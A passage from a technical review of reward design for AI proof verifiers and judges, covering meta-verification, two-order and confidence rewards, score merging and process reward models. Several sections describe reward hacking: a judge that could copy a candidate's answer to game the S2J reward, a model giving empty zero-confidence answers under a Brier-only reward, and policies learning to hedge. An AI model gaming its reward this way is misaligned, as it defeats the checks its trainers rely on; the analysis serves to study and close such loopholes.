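This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures.

Running the verifier several times should help with errors that it sometimes finds. If each report has a 20% chance of finding an error and the reports are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 reports will find it. But a proof with an error that the verifier can never find gets the label 1, and the next verifier then earns reward for missing that error too.

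Repeated checks are far from independent in practice. Kong and colleagues built a verifier that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single check. If its checks were independent, eight of them would all accept only 19% of valid proofs. Instead, all eight accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones, so the checks mostly repeated the same judgment, whether it was right or wrong.

Using different models may not solve the problem. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all four made mistakes on the same 26 of 200 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such proofs would have been less than one. Some of the 26 may have wrong labels.

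### Comparing reported errors with an expert's

Kong and colleagues, mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, compare a verifier's error reports with experts' notes. Their test has 888 proofs written by language models, at university and doctoral-exam level. Experts read each proof in full, because a harmless slip can come long before the error that ruins the proof. They marked the first fatal error and any lesser errors before it.

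A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares each report with the expert's notes and gives it a score:

- 1 if the report finds all the marked errors and adds no significant false ones
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false claims
- 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error
- 0 if its verdict is wrong

These scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The comparison is easier than DeepSeek's meta-verification, which has to decide without notes whether an error is real, but it works only on proofs an expert has already annotated.

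The table shows results for four of the eleven models tested. The scores in the last column depend on the quality of the reasons as well as the verdict.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
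| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Scoring the reasons as well as the verdicts lowered the score on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across all eleven models. This drop understates the problem because a rejection for entirely the wrong reason still gets half credit. GPT-5.5's correct rejections averaged 0.75, so anywhere from almost none to about half of them could have missed the fatal error.

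Proof graders can miss errors as well as invent them. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to reject most of the invalid proofs, and checking reported errors cannot correct a report that lists none. GPT-5.5 also erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for things like routine omissions or harmless notation.

Kong and colleagues also used the four-level score as a reward to train a model with 35 billion parameters. They compared it with a reward for the verdict alone, then added other improvements one at a time. They tested on 94 proofs kept out of training and scored only the verdicts. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

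| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepted only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised its rejection of invalid proofs by 4.8 points without making it reject more valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs and could easily be chance. Balancing the training data better helped far more. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, so the team had language models repair about 1,200 of them and added the repaired proofs as valid examples. Yang and colleagues also found that balancing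 right and wrong solutions mattered a great deal.

### Half credit or none

The two designs reward an invented error differently. Suppose four rollouts judge the circle proof. One finds the gap, one invents an error and two approve the proof. Under the four-level score, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the invented error an advantage of +0.30, so training makes it more likely. Under DeepSeek's multiplied reward, the invented error gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two approvals.

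When no rollout finds the real error in a proof, the multiplied reward would be 0 for every rollout, so the verifier would learn nothing from that proof. Half credit is useful in this case because it still trains the verifier to treat the proof as suspect.

A third option is to train the two skills separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, tried this with a judge that decides whether an image fits its description. When the image is wrong, the judge draws a box around the error, and the reward depends on how much the box overlaps the correct one. A simple formula can measure the overlap, so the judge has no second model to exploit. When the two rewards are multiplied, a judge that gives the wrong verdict gets no feedback on its box, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes the training signal weak and noisy. They instead add separate exercises that reward only the box.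 Accuracy on their main benchmark was 66.8% instead of 66.1% for one model and 68.0% instead of 67.1% for another. These gains fit their argument but are small.

### Who checks the second checker

DeepSeek's meta-verifier learns from an outcome reward of its own, so it can give a report the right rating for a bad reason. A third model could check its reasons, but that model would need checking too. Shao and colleagues stop at two models because they think confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

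That is plausible, but the easier task can still be hard. In the RM-NLHF experiments, GPT-5 mini was unreliable at judging critiques unless it had a human critique to compare them with. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the advantage of being trained on expert ratings, but Shao and colleagues do not report how often it agrees with experts on new reports.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives a small example of one model checking another. GPT-5.4 disagreed with a proof verifier about 17 solutions, and manual inspection found GPT-5.4 right in 13 cases and the verifier right in 4. The second opinion was therefore useful, but in 10 of the 13 cases the verifier had accepted a solution with an important step missing, a kind of mistake that DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not check for. The inspection also covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal mistakes that both models made.

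False alarms are common on research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that GPT-5.5 reported in 16 proofs with the 24 errors that expert referees had found. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports, and it missed almost half of the errors the referees had found. GPT-5.5 also did the matching, so these figures depend partly on its judgment.

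Experts disagree too, which limits how well anyone can train or test a checker. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

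*LeanPRM* finds errors using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model writes each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, and the first step that Lean rejects marks where the proof fails. But Lean also rejects sound steps that the model has written incorrectly in Lean, so a second model has to decide which rejections reflect mathematical errors.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the results without seeing the labels. It disagreed with the label on only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found nothing wrong in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the types of failure that most often turned out to be coding problems. Claude still judged 13 of 30 steps sampled from the two largest remaining types to be sound. The team thinks most of these were correct steps that the second model had misclassified.

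The labels were still good enough to learn from. Part of the reward is the share of correct steps that the verifier marks correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect, so on most flawed proofs the verifier can't get this part by marking every step the same. On olympiad proofs graded by people, training raised the verifier's balanced accuracy from 53.8% to 66.4%, where guessing scores 50%. The same amount of training on human step labels for problems with final answers raised it to 57.0%. The practical benefit was smaller. When the verifier chose one of 16 proofs of the same statement, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.

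## Asking a judge for more than one bare verdict

Human comments, expert marks and formal proofs are expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the right-or-wrong labels but require more from the judge before rewarding it. The judge might have to give the right verdict twice, solve the problem itself, or state how sure it is.

### The right verdict in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter reward for J1 to reduce position bias, the effect of the answers' order on the verdict. The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the better answer both times.

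A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so it gets the ordinary reward half the time. It never gets the two-order reward, which requires the right verdict in both orders. A judge that flips a coin for each order gets the two-order reward a quarter of the time, the same as guessing on a four-option question. But a judge that always picks the longer answer does equally well under both rewards, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. If the longer answer is labeled the winner on 70% of questions, that judge gets the reward on 70% of them under either rule.

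The lower success rate for coin flips also helps less than it seems to, because a sound rollout loses its reward when the verdict in the other order is an unlucky guess. In the guessing model with 40% sound rollouts, if the trainer pairs rollouts from the two orders at random, the other verdict is right 70% of the time. A sound rollout then earns 0.70 on average and a guess earns 0.35. This gap of 0.35 is smaller than the 0.5 gap under the ordinary reward. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gap in advantage is 0.70 instead of 1.09. The rule therefore helps more with position bias than with guessing.

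The results fit this. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judge's scores on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that a program can check.

| Training | Accuracy, average of the two orders | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
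| Both orders, two-order reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The two-order reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from roughly 24% to 27%.

On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge with a penalty for wrong verdicts, and it scored 44.9%. GRPO's normalization should make this penalty equivalent to the ordinary reward. For their main J1 models, they used both orders with the ordinary reward.

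### Solving the problem before judging it

A model can often misjudge solutions to a problem that it can solve itself. Sun and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap and measure it as the share of problems that a model solves when asked directly but judges wrongly. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across several popular judges. When the prompt included the correct answer, every model judged about 95% of pairs of solutions correctly, so the main difficulty was finding the answer while judging.

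In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it praised a solution that gave (2, 2) and criticized the one that gave (8, 2).

Their method, S2J, has the judge write its own solution before its verdict:

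reward = 0.5 for a right solution + 0.5 for a right verdict

For problems with a definite answer, a program checks the judge's solution. For other requests, a separate reward model scores the judge's own answer and the two answers the judge has to compare. The judge earns the 0.5 if its answer scores closer to the better one than to the worse one. If the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, only the verdict counts.

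A judge that can't solve the problem and guesses the verdict averages 0.25, while a judge that gets both parts right earns 1. But a judge that solves the problem, then ignores its solution and guesses the verdict, still averages 0.75. Sun and colleagues intend the combined reward to tie the verdict to the solution, but adding the two parts does not do that directly, because a right verdict earns 0.5 whether or not the solution is right.

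The reward also has a loophole that the paper does not discuss. An open-ended solution is normally hard to guess, but here the judge sees two candidate answers, and in the mathematics data one of them is right. The judge can pick a candidate at random, vote for it and copy that candidate's final answer as its own solution. This earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the same as guessing under the ordinary reward. Having the judge solve the problem before it sees the answers would close the loophole.

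In practice, the method worked better than this suggests. The table shows how each part of the reward affected Qwen2.5-7B. PPE Preference, a companion to PPE Correctness, contains people's choices between chatbot answers.

| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
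| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Rewarding the solution alone made the model a worse judge, so skill at solving problems does not transfer to judging by itself. Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward cut the gap by another 9.3 points and raised accuracy by 3.0 and 1.6 points, probably because a correct written solution makes the comparison easier and the verdict reward can then teach the judge to use it.

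Part of the gap may come from lucky guesses rather than poor judging. It was largest on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at 44.5% before training and 32.5% after. The model probably "solved" some of these questions by guessing, so it would not be surprising if it judged them badly.

### Stating a confidence

Another way to discourage guessing is to ask the judge how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward for a model that gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1:

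reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. Damani and colleagues used the formula to train models that answer questions, but it also works for a judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin and claims certainty | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
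| Flips a coin and admits it | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is right 80% of the time and reports it | 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Is always right and certain | 100% | 1 | – | 1 |

A judge that is right with probability p maximizes its average reward by stating p as its confidence, and that average is then p². Damani and colleagues prove that training with this reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. A judge that guesses between two answers and states a confidence of 0.5 averages 0.75 less than a perfect judge, compared with 0.5 less under the ordinary reward.

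The reward for a right answer is 2q higher than the reward for a wrong one, so the more confidence a model reports, the more its reward depends on being right. Luck still matters, however. The coin-flipper that reports 50% confidence gets one point more when it is right than when it is wrong, the same difference as under the ordinary reward.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

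| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward nearly always gave a confidence of 90% to 100%, and its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The confidence reward almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On unfamiliar datasets, the model remained considerably miscalibrated.

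Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra thinking. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered the HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

### How a confidence reward can go wrong

The formula needs its accuracy term because, without it, a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero as a result.

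Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score can cause the same failure even when accuracy counts. The average reward for an honest answer is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For a coin flip this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an invalid answer with zero confidence scores 0. By this formula, giving up scores higher whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. In a toy task of predicting the next symbol from five possibilities, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave up on almost every question, while the one trained with the Brier score kept answering and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA the logarithmic score caused no such collapse, but accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% reached with the Brier score.

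Calibration does not test a judge's reasons. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, says it is 70% confident, and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.49 without reading either answer. A confidence reward can expose a shortcut that the judge is overconfident in, but it can't distinguish a well-calibrated shortcut from careful reasoning that is right equally often.

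### Ratings learned from right-or-wrong labels

A judge can also express confidence through a rating. At the chip company Cerebras, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (*Calibrated Reasoning*, 2025) trained a verifier to read two solutions to a problem and rate each from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). The labels record only whether each solution is right. The trainer converts a rating v into a probability that the solution is right, p = 0.1 + 0.08v. The verifier's reward is ln p if the solution is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong.

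If half the solutions are right, a verifier that always answers 10 averages −1.20 per solution, one that always answers 5 averages −0.69, and one that gives 10 to every right solution and 0 to every wrong one averages −0.11. Because p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, no solution can score below −2.30. This limit also distorts the scale a little, so a verifier that is 70% sure a solution is right should answer 7.5, and one that is 90% sure should answer 10.

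This reward has no separate term for accuracy, but it can't cause the collapse that Damani and colleagues saw. Their model could choose a bad answer and then correctly predict that it was bad. The verifier rates solutions that another model wrote, so it can't make its predictions easier.

Before training, the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, gave most solutions a 10, although only about half were right. After training, its ratings were spread across the scale and followed the share of right solutions much more closely. In a second stage of training, which added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5, the safe choice when a verifier can't tell whether a solution is right. Garg and colleagues responded by allowing longer reasoning and removing the hardest problems.

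The ratings helped decide when to stop generating solutions. The verifier rated two solutions at a time, and the solver wrote more only if both looked wrong. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 and used a quarter fewer tokens than majority voting. The verifier's written feedback helped less consistently. When GPT-OSS-20B used it to write a final answer, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 65% to 71%, or about two more problems out of 30. Two Qwen models gained two points or less on the same test. Garg and colleagues did not train a matching verifier with a plain right-or-wrong reward, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the graded reward.

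### Scores learned from preferences

Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version of J1 to rate single answers from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1, using only labels for which of two answers is better. The judge rates the two answers separately, so their order can't affect the scores. It receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the rating judge scored the better response higher in 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, well above the 43.9% that the best pairwise judge got right in both presentation orders. Most of this advantage comes from how correct judgments are counted. The rating judge gave equal scores in another 9.4% of pairs. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would raise its accuracy to 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's average for a single order.

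Ratings are more useful when the judge can make several attempts. Averaging 32 ratings raised the 70-billion-parameter version from 65.0% to 74.8%, partly by breaking ties. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts raised the matching judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%.

Feng and colleagues keep the same preference labels but give the judge a graded reward. Their judge writes a critique of one answer and is then asked, "Is this response good?" The answer's score is the probability that the judge would reply "Yes". Training then favors critiques that raise the better answer's score or lower the worse one's.

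Suppose four critiques of the better answer lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Feng and colleagues divide each probability by the sum of all four and subtract a quarter, which gives advantages of +0.07, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.07. The judge therefore keeps learning even if all four critiques put the pair in the right order, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would then provide no signal. The updates shrink as the judge assigns the right preference a higher probability.

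This method beat both the ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer and judges trained on bare verdicts, by up to 9.1 points in mathematics, 4.8 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 2.7 on following instructions. But a critique that praises the better answer for no good reason also raises that answer's score, so training still rewards the critique.

### BinaryPPO

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, apply a confidence-weighted reward to two-way classification, such as deciding whether a message is harmful. The model writes no critique. It chooses a label, and its reward depends on the probability p that it gave to that label:

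reward = κ log p if the label is right, −κ log p if it is wrong

The constant κ scales the reward. Pandey and Jin describe the reward as penalizing uncertain or wrong predictions, but the printed formula does not do this. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a right label gets a reward of zero or less and a wrong one gets zero or more. A model that guesses between two labels with probability 0.5 gets −0.69κ when right and +0.69κ when wrong. Its average is 0, the same as for a model that is always right and certain. The printed loss function also has sign errors, so the code probably does something different.

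The reported accuracy is very high, mostly 94% to 99% on eight datasets, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- **The baseline looks faulty.** Ordinary supervised training left accuracy at about 55% or less on IMDB movie reviews, which small models usually classify with more than 90% accuracy.
- **The tests seem to include training examples.** One dataset, JailbreakBench, has 200 prompts, and a score such as 84.5% is possible only if all 200 were in the test.
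- **The model also learns directly from the labels.** The loss function includes a supervised term, so the confidence reward may not be responsible for the gains.

When Pandey and Jin tested the models on data from other sources, five of six scores were between 50% and 62%. The sixth, 87%, was on new questions generated with the same kind of program as the training set. Removing the term that keeps the model's choices varied cut one model's accuracy on IMDB to 7.7%. Accuracy that far below chance means the model had learned to give the wrong label, so some part of the objective was training it toward wrong answers. These results are poor evidence for or against confidence rewards.

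### More levels are not more information

A rating from 0 to 10 looks more informative than a verdict, but the label may be exactly the same.

| Method | What the judge produces | What the labels settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | One verdict | Which answer is better |
| J1, two orders | Two verdicts | Which answer is better |
| J1, ratings | Two scores from 0 to 10 | Which answer is better |
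| Verdict with confidence | A verdict and a probability | Which answer is better |
| Garg and colleagues' verifier | Two ratings from 0 to 10 | Whether each solution is right |
| S2J, mathematics | A solution and a verdict | Which answer is better, and whether the judge's solution is right |

In the first four rows, the label carries at most one bit per pair, however much the judge writes. The verifier's labels carry up to two bits per pair, because both solutions can be right or both wrong. S2J also checks two things, though the loophole can make them the same guess. A label with three grades, like those for DeepSeek's proofs, or separate labels for several principles would also carry more information than a single verdict.

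J1's ratings have 101 possible values, but the extra levels can mean little. Two random scores put a pair in the right order 49.5% of the time, so guessing is almost as easy as with a bare verdict. Scores of 9.1 and 9.0 earn the same reward as 10 and 0, so training doesn't teach the judge how far apart the scores should be. The confidence rewards are stricter and give each level a meaning, because a judge that reports 70% confidence loses reward if it is right only half the time. However, they don't add information to the label.

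### When finer scores do harm

Scores can also differ between equally good answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. An established reward model gives Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gives Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

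If these were the only three rollouts, GRPO would give Djokovic an advantage of +1.41, Sock −0.68 and Farah −0.74. Training would discourage Farah, a right answer, slightly more than Sock, a wrong one. Even tiny differences can matter, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them when all the answers have similar scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues separately measure how well a reward model scores better answers above worse ones and how well it gives equally good answers nearly equal scores. Their remedy needs no new labels. They score each answer four times while randomly switching off a small part of the reward model, which shows how uncertain the score is. They then group the answers whose scores are probably close and replace the scores with whole numbers that rank the groups.

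The table gives results for two reward models on questions with several right answers.

| Reward model | Scores | Better answers scored higher | Equally good answers treated as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Original | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V1 | Merged into groups | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V1 | Two levels, split at the median | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| GRM | Original | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| GRM | Merged into groups | 82.6% | 78.5% |
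| GRM | Two levels, split at the median | 66.5% | 59.4% |

Splitting at the median into two levels loses a lot, because the median rarely falls exactly between the right and wrong answers. Grouping by uncertainty loses much less with Skywork, but with GRM it loses over 14 points of the first ability and gains 37 of the second. Merging also can't correct a wrong ranking. It would probably put Farah and Sock in the same group, which is better than placing Sock higher but still treats a right answer and a wrong one as equal.

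Viswanathan and colleagues then trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B, using original and merged scores from four reward models. In 10 of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, merged scores were better by more than one standard deviation, and original scores were never better by that much. This is a lenient test, and each setting had only three runs. In one comparison, average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with merged scores because one run failed, but the results varied too much for this to count as a difference.

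In some cases, training with merged scores still lowered accuracy, but by less than training with the original scores. With GRM and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, accuracy on the same mathematics test fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with the original scores and to 45.9% with merged ones.

A more controlled experiment shows why merging scores can help. Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models that mainly favored following instructions but also slightly favored hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the original scores hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. When the preference for hedging made up 20% of the reward model's training data, one policy answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". Merging the scores removed many of the small differences that rewarded hedging,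 and policies trained on the merged scores kept most of their ability to follow instructions.

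## Learning to check steps from outcome labels alone

A process reward model judges every step of a solution, so it normally learns from labels for every step. Those labels are expensive, and early experiments suggested that final-answer labels were a poor substitute. In September 2026, however, a new method trained a judge to find wrong steps by rewarding only its right-or-wrong verdicts.

### Step labels and answer labels compared

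*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two reward models built on GPT-4. One learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, using 100 solutions to each training problem. The other learned from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labelers stopped at the first wrong step. They mainly saw solutions that the current reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

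The step-trained model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is right. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a single very doubtful step can make the score low even if the model is confident in the rest.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and each method picked one. A second test used questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gives these results:

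| Method of choosing | MATH problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The model trained on step labels extended its lead over the answer-trained model as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the answer-trained model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores above the correct ones.

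This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two training sets differed in size and in how the team selected solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model took the place of human labelers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, which is "right" only if every step is right
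- one label for whether the final answer is right

Step labels worked best, and final-answer labels worked worst. Final-answer labels mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through wrong steps, and they don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location carries about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), while a right-or-wrong label carries at most one.

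An earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found much less difference between the two kinds of label on grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. When a majority vote chose the answers, 11.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. A reward model trained on answer labels reduced this to 4.4%, and one trained on step labels reduced it to 3.5%.

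The answer-trained model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the result may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

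### Right answers reached through wrong steps

One of their problems asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gives the right answer, 12.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how common such solutions are. They collected solutions from 12 open models and had experts mark the first wrong step in each. They kept a solution only if three experts agreed, which meant discarding about 30%. The remaining 3,400 come from four sets of problems:

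| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

A right final answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning in grade-school mathematics, but not at olympiad level. This may partly explain why step labels helped more on MATH than on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues instead attribute the difference to having many more step labels than Uesato and colleagues.

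ProcessBench has become a standard test of step checking. A model must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A model that approves everything gets every sound solution right and every flawed one wrong, so its F1 is zero. Rejecting a flawed solution earns no credit unless the model also names the first wrong step, so guessing helps much less than in a test with only two possible answers.

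### Step labels from sampled continuations

To avoid paying people to label steps, many developers estimate the labels by sampling. In the procedure described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a model receives the problem and the first few steps of a solution, then finishes the solution several times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, the steps so far count as correct. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SCAN* that with eight attempts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 attempts. A binary search for the first mistake reduces this to about 32.

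The labels are also imprecise, because they measure whether the model can still reach the right answer. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%, so the step will usually count as correct. If the work left after a correct step is so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight attempts will fail with probability 43%, in which case the step will count as wrong. Ding and colleagues found both kinds of error when they compared sampled labels with the experts' labels in ProcessBench.

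Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one reward model on 860,000 examples with sampled labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, the first scored 40.1 and the second 56.5. When the models instead picked the best of eight solutions, the first did better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%. A reward model can apparently be good at picking answers without being good at finding errors, although a majority vote beat both models, at 66.2%.

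### Rewarding only the verdict

*RL Tango* (2025) uses no step labels. It alternates between training a problem solver and training a judge. The judge assesses each step of the solver's work and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The judge's reward depends on the verdict and on whether its output follows the required format, which includes a justification for every step.

Early in training, most of the solver's solutions were wrong, and the judge soon learned to label every solution as wrong. *RL Tango* countered this by giving more weight to right or wrong solutions, whichever were rarer. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

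The trained judge, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for the untrained instruction-following version of that model. A separate experiment used a task whose steps a program could check, joining the last letters of a list of words. The judge's step checking improved there too, although the reward never depended on whether its step labels were right.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results with a simpler method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). It works as follows:

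1. The judge reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps.
2. It writes out its reasoning.
3. It labels each step 1 or 0, with 0 for a step that is wrong or depends on an earlier mistake.
4. It predicts whether the final answer is right.
5. It receives the ordinary outcome reward, based on that prediction alone.

As with any outcome reward, a correct verdict also reinforces the reasoning and step labels that came with it, whether or not they are accurate.

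One example asks for 0 raised to an enormous power. The solution applies the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. The rule is true, but here 0 is the base, so the judge marks that step wrong and rejects the answer. A judge that rejected the solution for an imaginary fault would get the same reward. TIPS therefore relies on the assumption behind Wen and colleagues' theorem, that sound reasoning leads to right verdicts more often than unsound reasoning does.

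### How much the theory guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z;Y|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R)

Its terms, all in bits, are:

- **I(Z;Y|R)** is what the written reasoning Z reveals about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal state R revealed before it wrote anything.
- **H(D|R)** is the uncertainty about the correct verdict D at that earlier point.
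- **H_b(P_e)** is the most uncertainty that can remain if the judge's verdicts are wrong with probability P_e.
- **H(D|Y,R)** is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the model knew which steps were right.

The proof has two parts. If the verdict was uncertain at first and the judge usually gets it right after reasoning, the reasoning must have supplied information about the verdict. If knowing the step labels would nearly determine the verdict, most of that information must also be about the steps.

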